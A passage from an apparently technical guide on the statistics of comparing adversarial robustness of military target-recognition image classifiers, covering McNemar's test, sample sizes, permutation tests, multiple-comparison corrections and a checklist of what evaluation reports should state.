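and a value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The attack must search for the worst alteration of each image separately for each network. Reusing alterations computed on the first network would make the second look too robust.

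The published percentages correspond to 1,836 and 1,789 correct images, so $b-c=47$. *ARMOR* doesn't report $b$ and $c$ separately, and the result depends on how often the two networks disagree. The last column shows how many independent images are needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true two-point drop.

| Images on which they disagree | $b$ and $c$ | p-value | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
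| 4% | 72 and 25 | under 0.0001 | 780 |
| 10% | 145 and 98 | 0.003 | 1,960 |
| 20% | 266 and 219 | 0.04 | 3,920 |
| 30% | 387 and 340 | 0.09 | 5,880 |

Detecting a drop of $\delta$ takes roughly $7.85\,\psi/\delta^2$ images, where $\psi$ is the disagreement rate. A one-point drop therefore takes four times as many images to detect as a two-point drop. If each network were tested on separate images, detecting a two-point drop would take about 7,400 images per network. The first two rows seem the most likely because a compressed network probably makes many of the same mistakes as the original. The drop is therefore probably real for these ten vehicles under this attack.

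The $\chi^2$ formula is unreliable when there are few disagreements. The free software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which compares models, switches to exact coin-toss probabilities below 25 disagreements. If a rare class has 12 disagreements that split 9 to 3, the exact p-value is 0.15, which is weak evidence despite the lopsided split.

McNemar's test also assumes independent images. To test whether the drop would extend to other vehicles, the laboratory can compute the difference in robust accuracy for each vehicle, then flip the signs of these differences in every possible combination. Ten vehicles give 1,024 combinations, and the p-value is the share of combinations whose average difference is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. If all the differences were the same size, a drop on nine of the ten vehicles would give a p-value of 0.02, and a drop on eight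 would give 0.11.

No paired test corrects for a weak attack, so if 8-bit rounding misleads PGD, the true drop could be larger than two points.

### Testing many classes and budgets at once

Comparing two networks on each of ten classes at three perturbation budgets takes 30 tests. If the networks were equally robust and the tests independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1-0.95^{30}$, or 79 percent. A finding such as "more robust on the T-62 at 4/255" could easily be due to chance.

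Holm's method limits the chance of any false finding to 5 percent. It sorts the 30 p-values, compares the smallest with $0.05/30$, the next with $0.05/29$, and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. A p-value of 0.003 for one class would fail the first comparison. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of findings that are false, which suits a search for classes worth investigating.

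Large tests need these corrections too. Chandrahas reanalyzed nine language models' scores on a 14,042-question test. After correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not statistically significant, including one of 1.3 points. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and so could not run paired tests, which might have found some of those gaps significant.

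The simplest approach is to choose one main comparison before testing, such as robust accuracy over all classes at 8/255. The laboratory can then treat results for single classes and other perturbation budgets as tentative and check them on new images.

### What a report should state

Draft guidance from NIST, written for language models, asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond the test, according to Executive Gov. A report on a target recognizer should state:

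- the number of test images, classes and distinct vehicles, and which of those vehicles also appear in the training images;
- how the laboratory split the data, and whether neighboring views or the same patch of ground appear on both sides;
- the perturbation budget, the brightness scale it applies to, and any physical alterations tested;
- every attack, with its loss, step size, number of steps and restarts, and what the attacker knows;
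- robust accuracy under AutoAttack and at least one adaptive attack, counting an image as a failure if any attack succeeds;
- what happened when the laboratory doubled the number of attack steps and raised the budget;
- standard and robust accuracy for each class, as counts as well as percentages;
- the type of interval, the value of $\rho$ behind it, and whether it applies to new views or new vehicles;
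- the result of every training run, and which images the laboratory used to choose the checkpoint;
- for each comparison, the values of $b$ and $c$, the number of other comparisons made and the correction applied;
- a file listing each test image, its vehicle and the outcome of each attack, so that others can repeat the calculations.
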